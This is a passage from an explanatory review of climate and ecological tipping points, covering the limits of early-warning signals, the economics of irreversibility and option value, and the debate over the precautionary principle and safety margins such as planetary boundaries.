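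The data are a further problem. There are few sea-surface measurements from the 19th century, so the dataset fills the gaps with values close to the average. This makes early fluctuations look smaller than they were, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. Two other temperature datasets give estimated tipping dates spread over thousands of years. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the estimate to about 2100. Morr and colleagues found that the original calculation weighted areas incorrectly and included water covered by sea ice. After they fixed these errors, the rise in variance and autocorrelation was no longer significant.

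Morr and colleagues accept that the circulation may already have become less stable, and none of this shows that it is safe. Their criticism is strongest against the predicted date of 2065. Policymakers have reason to worry about a collapse this century, but not to plan around that year.

### Missed alarms

Critical slowing down happens when a stable state gradually approaches a fold, so systems that tip in other ways can do so without it. In the cubic model at m = 1, noise of strength 0.5 tips the system after about 1,000 time units on average. The recovery rate stays at 4.04 throughout, and the fluctuations can't be used to predict when a run of random pushes will tip the system. A single large shock can also tip a system without warning.

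Whether rate-induced tipping gives a warning depends on how the rate changes. In Ashwin and colleagues' equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − c, the recovery rate is 2√c at every fixed value of λ, so studying the system with λ held fixed would give no warning. When λ rises at a steady speed r, the recovery rate falls to 2√(c − r). Recovery therefore slows before tipping if r increases slowly towards c, but there is no warning if λ suddenly starts to rise faster than c.

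Some systems fluctuate less before they tip. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes cases of "critical speeding up", in which recovery becomes faster as a transition approaches. This can happen when changing conditions narrow the basin of attraction instead of flattening it, so that variance and autocorrelation fall.

The collapse of the Atlantic circulation in the 4,400-year climate model run also lacked the classic signals, although the added fresh water increased very slowly. Herrera-Marín set alarm levels from a stable part of the run and used only the data available at each moment. The autocorrelation of the circulation's strength never reached its alarm level in more than 1,300 years, and it fell below zero in the last decades before the collapse. The variance exceeded its alarm level only briefly.

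One possible reason is that the strength at a single latitude is only one measurement of an entire ocean. In *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026), Herrera-Marín proves that a single measured quantity shows slowing down if several conditions hold, including that the part of the system losing stability affects that quantity and that random disturbances reach that part. If the part losing stability oscillates, the variance still rises, but the autocorrelation need not approach 1.

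### False alarms and short records

Variance rises whenever disturbances get stronger, even if the system is no closer to a fold. Since V = s²/(2α), doubling s² through stormier weather has the same effect on variance as halving the recovery rate α. Comparing variance with autocorrelation helps, because stronger disturbances alone do not change autocorrelation. But autocorrelation can also rise if disturbances last longer, for example if wet years start to come in runs.

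Real slowing down can also occur without a fold. Take dx/dt = ax − x³ + m with a = −0.1, which has only one stable state at every m. As m rises from −1 to 0, the recovery rate falls from 2.9 to 0.1, and the variance grows about 29-fold if the noise is weak. As m continues to 1, the rate climbs back to 2.9. The state changes steeply but can retrace its path if m is reversed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that the signals cannot by themselves distinguish a catastrophic transition from a reversible one.

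Short records make both kinds of error more likely. A variance estimated from a record of length T has a typical error of √(2/(αT)) as a fraction of the true value, where α is the recovery rate. At a recovery rate of 1 per year, 50 years of data give an error of 20%. At half that rate the error is 28%, so the estimate becomes less precise as recovery slows near the fold.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen applied this to the Atlantic overturning circulation, using an earlier version of their fit in which the approach to the fold takes 110 years. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable only after the system has covered more than half the distance, about 47 years before the fold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point takes a window of about 75 years. From about 16 years before the fold, the average wait for random fluctuations to cause a collapse is shorter than the 50-year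 window. So even if the model is right, the useful warning period is about three decades. Hastings and colleagues note that many proposed methods need longer and better records than ecologists have.

### Warnings that come too late

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, asked how early a warning has to come. They simulated a lake that received phosphorus either from farm soil or directly from a factory pipe, and increased the phosphorus until the lake turned green. They reran the simulation with managers intervening a set number of years before the change.

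In the slow response, managers took 10 years to act and another 50 to halve phosphorus inputs. This prevented the change with 30 years' warning if the phosphorus came from a pipe. With farm phosphorus, the warning had to come at least 70 years ahead. Even if managers acted at once and ended all new inputs within two years, they needed at least 35 years' warning, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus it had already stored.

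Contamin and Ellison also tested six indicators, scoring each by its percentage of false alarms plus five times its percentage of late warnings, because missing a change does more harm than a false alarm. For farm phosphorus, the best two kept this score below 30 only up to about five years ahead. For phosphorus from a pipe, they kept it below 30 up to 40 years ahead, partly because the inflow from a pipe varies less. So the indicators worked best where managers could respond quickly, and their warnings for farmland came decades too late.

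These figures come from one model. Contamin and Ellison designed their method for lakes without folds and expected indicators to behave less smoothly near a fold. A late warning still had some value in their simulations, because acting earlier shortened the recovery even when it could not prevent the change.

### Newer detectors

Machine-learning detectors learn from many simulated systems, some of which tip and some of which do not. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), they catch more true cases than the classic indicators, raise fewer false alarms, and can warn earlier. With a newer approach, detectors trained only on folds can recognise rate-induced and noise-induced tipping reasonably well. But detectors still tend to raise false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data, which is likely to be a problem for any real ocean or forest.

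When few systems are near a threshold, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 5 of every 100 lakes are about to tip, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag about 14 lakes, of which only 4 or 5 are about to tip. That may be acceptable if the response is minor, such as taking more samples, but not if it means closing farms.

Physics-based indicators measure changes in a known feedback. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, propose tracking how much fresh water the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In their model, this quantity reached a minimum about 26 years before the circulation collapsed. They conclude from observations that the real circulation is on course to tip.

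A minimum is easy to see in a finished record but hard to recognise while it is happening, because any temporary upturn looks the same. When Herrera-Marín applied the indicator year by year, it signalled a minimum 45 times, only for later data to overturn each signal. Its final alarm came 29 years before the simulated collapse.

Herrera-Marín also built a detector that estimates the circulation's stability from its past behaviour at several depths. It gave an alarm 77 years before the collapse, but Herrera-Marín had found the alarm rule while studying that same run. For other simulations, Herrera-Marín fixed the rules before looking at the data.

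| Simulations | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovery of the circulation in the same run | failed, as no alarm was active at the chosen date of recovery |
| Four collapses under rising greenhouse gases | warned of all four, 8 to 35 years ahead |
| Three collapses caused by noise | warned of none |
| Three runs without a collapse, about 1,400 years in total | no false alarms |

This is a better test than most indicators have had, though all the runs come from one climate model. The four successes are also not fully independent, because two of the runs share their early years and the same alarm counts for both. One of the three noise-induced collapses happened before the detector had enough data.

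### What a warning reveals about recovery

Warning signals of a collapse give almost no information about the recovery threshold, because they depend on the shape of the curve near the collapse fold. The equation that describes this region, dy/dt = m + y², has no second stable state, so y grows without limit once it passes the fold. The fold equation that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted also lacks a second stable state, so even a correct collapse date would not show whether the Atlantic circulation could restart.

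In the lake equation, a green lake with a removal rate b of 0.60 clears after a small further cut in inflow, while one with b = 0.50 never clears by cutting inflow alone. Both slow down in the same way as they approach collapse, so an ecologist could not tell from the fluctuations which one a small cut would restore. To tell, the ecologist would need to know about the feedbacks that would keep the lake green, such as how much phosphorus the sediment holds.

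But slowing down can help people who are trying to reverse a change. In the cubic model, a system in the upper state slows down as m falls towards the recovery threshold at −2, just as the lower state does near 2. Its recovery rate is 6 at m = 0 and 1.16 at m = −1.9. If fluctuations grow in a degraded lake as a manager cuts its inflow, the manager may therefore have reason to continue, even though the lake is still green.

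Herrera-Marín's failed test gives some support for this. One alarm began about 600 years before the simulated circulation started to recover and was still active at that point. It counted as a failure because it ended 12 years before the date that Herrera-Marín's rules had set as the recovery. The detector was also in alarm for 45% of that part of the run, and two of its shorter alarms were plainly false. The detector could indicate that the collapsed state was becoming less stable, but not how much further the fresh water had to fall.

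## How irreversibility changes the value of waiting

Warnings seldom show where a threshold is, so people usually have to decide how much fertiliser may enter a lake, or how much carbon dioxide may enter the air, without knowing how much would cross it. Economists compare the expected gains and losses of each choice. Hysteresis affects that comparison because it makes losses last longer and cost more to end.

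### A worked decision

Suppose farms around a clear lake want to release an extra load of phosphorus, which would bring a gain of 5 a year in some unit of money. There is a 20% chance that the load pushes the lake past an unknown threshold, after which people lose 30 a year in fishing, swimming and drinking water. Later money counts for less, at a discount rate of 5% a year, so a gain of 5 every year forever is worth 5/0.05 = 100 today.

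If people can undo the crossing, they notice it after a year, stop the extra load, and the lake clears at once. That year costs them a net 25, or about 24 in today's money. Going ahead is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 24 ≈ +75

If the loss is permanent, stopping the load doesn't help, so the farms keep their gain of 5 while the lake's users lose 30 every year. A net loss of 25 a year for ever is worth −500 today, and going ahead is worth

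0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20

In the permanent case, the load brings a sure gain of 5 a year and a chance p of losing 30 a year. It is worthwhile only if 30p is less than 5, so p must be below one in six. The discount rate cancels out because the gain and the loss both last forever. In the reversible case, going ahead is worthwhile unless p exceeds about 81%.

Many lakes fall between these extremes and stay green for some years after the load stops.

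| Years the lake stays green after the load stops | Value of going ahead at a 20% chance | Chance above which going ahead does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +75 | 81% |
| 10 | +31 | 29% |
| 20 | +4 | 21% |
| 30 | −13 | 18% |
| for ever | −20 | 17% |

The table would be the same whether the lake was recovering slowly or was in a second stable state. A second stable state adds a cost, because people have to cut phosphorus below its original level. If a 20-year recovery also required cuts costing 10 a year, the value of going ahead would fall from +4 to about −20, no better than if the loss were permanent.

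People may also choose not to reverse a change even when they could. Without the extra cuts, once recovery takes more than about 37 years, it costs less to keep the load and accept a green lake. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, distinguish this economic irreversibility from technical irreversibility. The decision depends on whether reversing the change would ever be worth the cost.

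The discount rate matters a lot when the loss begins late. If the permanent loss of 30 a year started more than 37 years after the crossing, going ahead would be worthwhile in this calculation even if the crossing were certain. For an ice sheet that takes centuries to melt, the decision depends heavily on how much weight people give to the distant future.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Now suppose people can study the lake for ten years and learn for certain whether the extra load would tip it. The study is free, and its only drawback is the delay. If the chance of tipping is only 10%, going ahead now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 40, even if the loss is permanent.

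The study has a 90% chance of showing that the load is safe, in which case the farms receive a gain worth 100 in ten years. That prospect is worth about 55 today, so waiting is better than going ahead, even though going ahead has a positive expected value.

Someone who ignored the chance to learn would value a ten-year delay at only 25, because it would bring the same 40 ten years later. The study adds about 31. People can use its result only if they have not yet released the load, so the whole 31 counts in favour of waiting.

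Economists call the extra value of waiting before an irreversible choice option value, or quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, as did Claude Henry, separately, that same year. They considered land that people could develop now or keep wild, without knowing how much future generations would value it. Anyone who ignores the chance of learning more understates the benefit of keeping the land wild, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

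The case for waiting depends on the loss being irreversible. If people could undo the crossing at once, going ahead now would be worth 88 at a 10% chance of crossing, compared with 55 for waiting. They would learn about the threshold by trying the load, and a mistake would lead to only one bad year. When the loss is permanent, waiting for the study is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about 17 years.

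A study may not find the threshold. Carpenter's lecture *Ecological Economics of Water Quality* describes simulated managers who adjust a lake's phosphorus target and update their estimates from the results. Experiments that change the phosphorus load can tip the lake, which improves the estimates. Where many similar lakes exist, managers can experiment on a few to protect the rest.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the theory to polluted lakes, using a model in which an authority decides in each of three periods whether to build a treatment plant. They call a period critical if, should the authority not build by the end of it, building later would never be worthwhile, whatever it learned in the meantime. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for building, because later information would be useless to an authority that had not built.

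The effect is less clear if the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, as with an ice sheet that has passed its threshold but would survive if warming fell soon enough. An authority that does nothing can still use new information during the delay, so information has value whether or not it acts now, and the prospect of learning could favour either choice. Temporary damage can have the same ambiguous effect. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information is usually worth more to an authority that has acted, but they leave that question to case studies.

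The case for keeping options open also depends on people's preferences. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. It holds if information becomes more valuable as people have more flexibility to use it.

### Money sunk in prevention

Spending on prevention can also be irreversible. A town that builds a treatment plant cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to delay prevention, while the risk of irreversible damage is a reason to act sooner.

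Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines the two effects in one calculation, in which polluters emit 300,000 tons a year of a substance that builds up, and 2% of the stock disappears each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. Society can end the emissions for good by spending $2 billion, and the discount rate is 4%.

Ending the emissions prevents damage worth $2.5 billion today, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours acting now, by $0.5 billion. But suppose that in ten years everyone will learn whether the damage per ton is $10 or $30 a year, with equal chances. Society could wait, and spend the money only if the damage turns out to be $30.

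Waiting postpones spending the $2 billion and gives an even chance of never spending it, which saves $1.33 billion on average. It also causes $1.24 billion of expected damage. Of this, $0.82 billion comes from emissions during the ten years, and $0.42 billion from the emissions that continue afterwards if the damage turns out to be low. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion.

| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
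|---|---|---|
| As above | wait | $0.087 billion |
| Only 1% of the stock disappears each year | act now | $0.162 billion |
| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton | wait | $0.506 billion |
| Damage is $0 or $40, and only 1% disappears | wait | $0.341 billion |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost if it reverses the policy | act now | $0.098 billion |

Longer-lasting pollution and recoverable spending both favour acting now. Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting in this model, even though it makes the worst case worse. Society would spend the money in the bad case whether it acted now or later, so only the good case changes the decision. Spending $2 billion is a bigger mistake if the pollution does no damage than if it does $10 of damage a ton.

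In Pindyck's model, the pollutant decays at a constant rate and there is no tipping point, so a delay only adds to the stock of pollutant. A tipping point could make delay much more expensive. In the first row of the table, a 1% chance that the ten-year delay causes a permanent loss worth $8.7 billion today would cancel the advantage of waiting.

Sunk costs are often the stronger of the two effects. Sims re-examines that finding for an avoidable tipping point in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) describe an environmental threshold and an economic threshold that guide policy when both effects are present. Waiting is most attractive when prevention is expensive and permanent, the tipping point is probably far away, and the uncertainty will soon be resolved. Acting now is better when people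 could scale prevention back later and the system may tip before they learn more.

### How far to stay from an uncertain threshold

Managers usually choose a level of pollution or harvest each year rather than making a single yes-or-no choice. Each time, they have to decide how far to stay from a possible tipping point.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock used their lake equation to find the phosphorus inflow that gives the largest discounted benefit, counting both farm profits and the value of a clear lake. The best inflow was usually lower when they included variable weather, delays in carrying out policy or uncertainty about the lake's parameters than when they assumed that nothing varies and the manager knows the equation exactly. They recommend setting targets below those from models that ignore these complications, because real lakes have all of them. Carpenter adds in his lecture that the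 best inflow is also lower if recovery is slow or impossible.

A simple example shows why uncertainty lowers the target. Suppose each unit of phosphorus earns 1 a year, farms can release at most 150 units, and crossing the threshold permanently costs 100 a year. If the manager knows the threshold is 75, the best load is just below 75. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 90, each unit between 60 and 90 adds a 1-in-30 chance of losing 100 a year. The expected loss of 3.3 exceeds the gain of 1, so the best load is 60, even though the average threshold is still 75.

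However, more uncertainty does not always mean more caution. If the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 150, each extra unit of load brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of only 0.67, so the best load is the full 150, which is certain to tip the lake. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) report in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* that Nicholas Brozovic and Wolfram Schlenker found a similar pattern in 2008. As random variation increased, the best policy at first became more cautious, but when the variation was very large, caution reduced the risk too little to be worthwhile.

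Polasky and colleagues studied a fishery that may suddenly change state. Fish left in the sea are an investment whose return is their growth. Without the risk of such a change, the best stock is the one at which an extra unit of fish adds growth at exactly the discount rate. They asked how the risk changes this stock, depending on whether the fishery might collapse entirely or only become less productive, and on whether the number of fish left in the sea affects the risk.

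The table applies their formulas to their example growth curves. An unfished stock settles at 1 before the change and 0.75 after it. With a discount rate of 5%, the best stock without risk is 0.475. The other figures assume a yearly risk of 5% in the first column and 0.2(1 − s)² in the second, where s is the stock. The two risks are equal at a stock of 0.5.

| Effect of the change | Best stock if the risk is fixed | Best stock if more fish lower the risk |
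|---|---|---|
| All the fish disappear | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| The fish grow more slowly | 0.475 | 0.53 |

A fixed risk of total collapse makes the fleet catch more, because fish left in the sea may disappear before anyone can sell them. For the same reason, the risk of fire can lead a forest owner to cut timber early. If a larger stock also lowers the risk, the fleet has a reason to leave more fish in the sea, and either effect can be stronger. Here the second effect is stronger, but if the risk hardly depended on the stock, the best stock would be below 0.475.

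If the change only slows growth and the risk is fixed, the best stock to keep before the change is the same as without risk, because the fish survive the change and the fleet can still sell the surplus. This assumes that the price and the cost of catching each fish don't depend on how much the fleet catches. If a larger stock instead lowers the risk, the best policy is always more cautious. Polasky and colleagues apply this result to climate change, where it implies lower emissions.

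In their model, the change happens once and is permanent. The extra caution depends on how much less the fishery is worth afterwards, so a change that people could soon reverse would justify less caution. In a 2003 lake model by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, the best policy is typically to let the lake collapse from time to time and then restore it.

### What tipping adds to the price of carbon

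For climate policy, economists express these risks as a price called the social cost of carbon. It is the value today of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They estimate it with models that link the economy to the climate, and several teams have compared estimates made with and without tipping points.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who does not know where a threshold for a permanent climate shift lies and learns about it by watching how the climate responds each year. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016) includes three tipping points that affect one another. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* covers five, with probabilities based on a survey of experts. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* estimates the damage from higher temperatures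 and sea levels separately for 180 countries.

| Study | Effect on the carbon price | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | optimal tax rises more strongly over time | peak warming up to 0.5 °C lower under the best policy |
| *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* | optimal tax nearly doubles | peak warming about 1 °C lower; cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century up by nearly 150% |
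| *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points* | social cost rises from $15 to $116 a tonne | includes a change in assumed attitudes to risk |
| *Economic impacts of tipping points* | social cost rises by about 25% | about a 10% chance that it more than doubles |

The nearly eightfold increase comes from combining tipping points with more realistic assumptions about how policymakers treat uncertainty, not from tipping points alone. Attitudes to risk can change a decision. In the lake example with a 10% chance of permanent loss, the expected loss is 60 and the gain is 100. A community willing to pay twice the expected loss to avoid the danger would weigh a loss of 120 against the gain of 100 and refuse the load.

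The 25% increase is an average over many possible outcomes, a few of them very expensive. The two tipping points with the largest effects are thawing permafrost and the breakdown of methane hydrates, icy deposits of methane under the sea floor. Both release greenhouse gases. The study describes most of its numbers as probable underestimates, because it could not include some tipping points, links between them and kinds of damage that other researchers had not yet modelled.

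The weakest step in such estimates is converting physical change into money. In *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016) traced the damage figures in one widely used model from 2000, where catastrophes made up about two-thirds of all climate damage, to a 1994 survey of experts on how likely warming was to cut global income by a quarter. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, natural scientists put the chance at 12% on average, while economists outside environmental economics put it at 0.4%. The modellers later doubled the average estimates without further explanation. The survey did not cover how warming would cause such a loss.

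Slow changes are especially hard to price. Kopp and colleagues suggest that people might adapt to six to nine metres of sea-level rise at little cost if it took thousands of years. If so, a model that counts the whole loss when the ice sheet passes its threshold would give too high a price. But a model that stops after a century or two would leave out most of the damage.

These studies compare a climate that can tip with one that can't. To find out how much of the increase comes from hysteresis, economists would have to run the same model with reversible tipping. In the lake example, making the tipping reversible raises the value of going ahead from −20 to +75, but the climate result could be quite different because the losses arrive at different times.

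Other economists have changed the method instead of adding more tipping points. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* uses tools from finance to price carbon, and includes in the price what people would pay to insure against very high damage. In *Policy with stochastic hysteresis*, Riabov and Tsyvinski (2021) let climate damage depend on the whole history of emissions instead of only the amount of carbon dioxide left in the air. In their model, an emission that does little harm now can have large effects later, and the best tax depends on the order in which past emissions occurred. They derive a formula for how that tax changes over time, but do not estimate a price.

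## The precautionary argument and its critics

Economists can price a tipping point only if they can estimate how likely people are to cross it and what the crossing would cost. For an ice sheet or an ocean current, both estimates are shaky. Many people think the case for caution holds anyway, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A harmful change of state is possible.
2. Nobody can locate its threshold in advance.
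3. Undoing the change would take a reversal far beyond the threshold, or is impossible.
4. Holding back costs less than the change would, and people can stop holding back later.

They conclude that people should keep a margin between present conditions and the estimated threshold.

Any harmful change is a reason for care, but hysteresis is a reason for more, because it makes the harm harder to undo. If a lake cleared as soon as its phosphorus inflow fell back below the threshold, farmers could add phosphorus until the water turned green and then cut back slightly. With hysteresis, the lake could stay green for decades after they cut back, so they have a reason to stop well short of the threshold.

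### Possible harms are easy to find

In December 2023 Haitham Al Ghais, Secretary General of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues note in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that campaigners against fossil fuels might have welcomed the same tipping point. If the mere possibility of lasting harm were enough to justify precaution, the precautionary argument would require governments both to keep fossil fuels and to give them up.

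Imagined losses can also be as large as anyone likes. In the lake decision of the previous section, a permanent loss of 30 a year outweighed a gain of 5 if the chance of the loss was above one in six. If someone claims the loss would be 30 million a year, it outweighs the gain at any chance above one in six million.

The usual reply is to ask for evidence of a mechanism. Global Tipping Points (2023) looks for a self-propelling feedback behind each proposed tipping point, partly to avoid "gratuitous alarmism". Greenland's ice sheet easily meets this standard because scientists understand the feedbacks, can reproduce them in models and have evidence of past ice loss. Al Ghais's warning would have to meet the same standard.

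Carpenter thinks regime shifts can give precaution a scientific basis where people have seen them often, as with green lakes and collapsed fisheries. But ecosystems have also changed in unprecedented ways, and a standard of evidence that required precedents would miss every first case. It seems reasonable to accept a well-understood feedback as grounds for precaution without a precedent, but not the mere possibility of a shift. The surveys that find few thresholds are evidence against a threshold in an ecosystem about which nothing else is known, but they are much weaker evidence where the feedback is known.

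### The threshold may be far away

Estimates of the warming that would shut down the Atlantic circulation range from 1.4 to 8 °C. If the true threshold is 7 °C, people who hold warming below 2 °C only to protect the circulation will have gained nothing by it.

The far end of such a range usually matters less than the near end. In the earlier example of a lake whose threshold lay somewhere between 60 and 90 units of phosphorus, the best load was 60. If the threshold could be as high as 150, each unit above 60 would bring an expected loss of 1.1 instead of 3.3. That is still more than the gain of 1, so the best load remains 60. Raising the upper limit changes the decision only if it makes a near threshold so unlikely that the expected loss falls below the gain.

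Thresholds may also be closer than estimated. Dearing and colleagues cite experiments and models in which adding a second source of stress, speeding up the change or increasing the noise made systems tip substantially earlier. A threshold estimated by changing one condition slowly would then be too high for a system under several pressures at once.

A harder objection is that there may be no threshold value to find. Kopp and colleagues point out that in at least some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others with identical greenhouse gas emissions. Better science could narrow the estimated range of a fixed threshold, but it could not remove this randomness, so a "margin from the threshold" would have no exact meaning. If the chance of collapse rises with warming, people can still limit warming to keep that chance at a level they accept, so a looser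 form of the precautionary argument still holds.

In a few cases, people can locate the threshold. Dai and colleagues did so for yeast, and managers with many similar lakes could push a few of them until they turned green. If that works, the managers can leave a small margin for the other lakes. Warning signals are a poor substitute for locating the threshold, because other causes can produce the same statistics. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem.

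### Many changes may reverse easily

Dearing and colleagues argue that most ecosystems and landscapes may be "soft" systems, which change in small steps and recover with only weak hysteresis. If so, fewer places need a safety margin than supporters of the precautionary argument think, and managers elsewhere could safely correct their mistakes.

This is a strong objection to applying the argument everywhere, but it does not remove the need for caution. A system that changes in steps can still have a wide hysteresis loop, as the five dryland patches showed. Slow recovery can also be nearly as bad as no recovery. In the lake decision, a green state lasting 30 years made the extra load a bad choice whether the lake had one stable state or two.

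The third reason is that, as Börner and Dijkstra (2026) note in *To tip or not to tip*, people can confirm irreversibility only by actually reversing the conditions. For the Atlantic circulation, this would mean letting it collapse and then trying to restart it. Schröder and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system has alternative stable states. That standard is sensible for deciding what to publish but less suited to deciding what to risk, because wrongly assuming that a collapse is reversible can do far more harm than wrongly assuming that it is irreversible.

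Definitions of "tipping point" differ on reversibility. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, require a change that persists and is hard to reverse. Börner and Dijkstra use the term whenever a positive feedback produces a lasting shift out of proportion to its cause, even if the shift is reversible. Anyone who uses a tipping point to justify a safety margin therefore has to show separately that recovery would be slow or difficult.

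Soft systems also limit what a margin can achieve. In the theory of patterned vegetation, the first changes come before stress reaches the fold. A margin that keeps rainfall above the fold would not save the first stripes of shrubs, although herders might take their loss as a warning of worse to come.

### Holding back can do lasting harm

Contrary to the fourth premise, restraint is often neither cheap nor temporary. Harper, Rytwinski and colleagues describe the example of western Baltic cod in *A multi-realm perspective on applying potential tipping points to environmental decision-making*. Overfishing and warmer water reduced the number of adult cod until the stock could no longer reproduce well. The stock needed much lower catches to recover, but limiting catches endangered the fishing communities. A port that loses its boats, buyers and young workers may not get them back when the fish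 return.

Economists also call this kind of effect hysteresis. Abrams and colleagues give the example of unemployment that stays high after a recession ends. Restraint can therefore push people past a threshold, as well as imposing the sunk costs that Pindyck counts.

The cod example also supports the other side, because modest limits imposed earlier would probably have done less damage than severe ones imposed after the collapse. The fair comparison is often between a small restriction now and a larger one later. In e-mc2.gr's interview *‘A cascade can be more positive’*, Timothy Lenton applies this to climate, calling the upfront cost of ending carbon emissions "a great investment" because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. That is plausible for rich countries but less obvious for a country where many people lack electricity, unless others help to pay.

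Some precautionary measures are neither cheap nor safe. Kopp and colleagues write that if scientists knew that exactly 1.50 °C of warming would destroy the ice sheets and reefs, governments might feel justified in spraying particles into the stratosphere to hold warming at 1.49 °C. The spraying could itself cause harm. The precautionary argument does not support such a measure, because it favours only restraint that people can relax if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared.

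### Versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known official version of the precautionary argument is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

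The precautionary principle is weaker than it sounds because it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act, and it covers only cost-effective measures. But it applies to "serious or irreversible" damage, so irreversible damage counts even if it is not especially serious. Carpenter quotes the principle with "and" instead of "or", which would cover much less. A lake that turned green for one summer could count as serious damage under the official wording but not under Carpenter's version. Carpenter also lists questions the principle leaves open, including how probable the threat must be and to whom the measures must be cost-effective.

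Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they are paralysing, because regulation creates risks as well. A ban on nuclear power might lead to more coal being burned, so a strong principle would forbid both building the reactors and banning them. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

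Sunstein nevertheless accepts a narrower rule for irreversible harm. If people face a lasting loss and expect to learn more later, they should be willing to give up something extra now to keep their options open. In the lake example with a ten-year study, this option value from the previous section was about 31, so under Sunstein's rule the community should be willing to give up at most that much. Applying the rule still requires some idea of the probabilities. It also requires a test of seriousness, because every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, and money spent on prevention may be irreversible too.

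In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different version of the precautionary argument. It uses maximin, a rule John Rawls discussed, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, maximin is absurd, because it would forbid crossing a road. Gardiner follows Rawls in limiting it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and face other options with outcomes they cannot accept. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which answers the complaint about bare possibilities.

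The lake decision with a 20% chance of tipping fails the first condition, so Gardiner's version would leave it to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The Atlantic circulation fits better, because the estimated probabilities are unreliable and a collapse could be disastrous. Whether the second condition holds depends on who is deciding. A rich country might give up little by burning less fuel, but a poor one might give up a great deal. So even this careful version can justify caution for some people but not for others who face the same threshold.

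### Safety margins in practice

A manager who accepts the argument still has to choose a safety margin, which has to cover both uncertainty about the threshold and the time it takes to respond. Suppose a lake's threshold is somewhere between 60 and 90 units of phosphorus, the load is growing by 2 units a year, and a new rule takes ten years to stop the growth. To keep the load from passing 60, the manager has to start when it is 40, although the middle estimate of the threshold is 75.

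Responses to ecological damage can easily take more than a decade. Harper and colleagues describe alpine meadows on the Tibetan Plateau that turned into bare black soil under heavy grazing, fencing and growing numbers of pika, a small burrowing mammal. The first signs appeared in a few pastures, and herders responded one pasture at a time. Almost 15 years passed before anyone considered managing the whole landscape.

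Other pressures can also use up a safety margin. According to Abrams and colleagues, the stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and the extent of clearing. A limit on clearing that is safe today may be unsafe after another half a degree of warming.

The most ambitious set of safety margins is the planetary boundaries, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. They chose nine processes, including climate change, ozone loss and the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and set limits for most of them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, explain how the limit for carbon dioxide was chosen. Evidence from past climates suggested that the polar ice sheets had tipped somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, so Rockström and colleagues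 put the boundary at 350, the safe end of that range. The concentration is now above 425. By 2025, scientists using the framework judged that seven of the nine boundaries had been crossed.

Critics object that many of the nine processes have no known global threshold. In a 2012 review, the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued this about six of them, including land use, fresh water and the loss of species. In 2018 the ecologist José Montoya and colleagues argued that the boundary for biodiversity had no sound basis and could encourage harm, because people may treat everything short of a limit as safe. Rockström and colleagues replied that critics were confusing boundaries with tipping points, and that a boundary marks where the risk begins to rise, whether or not there is an abrupt threshold.

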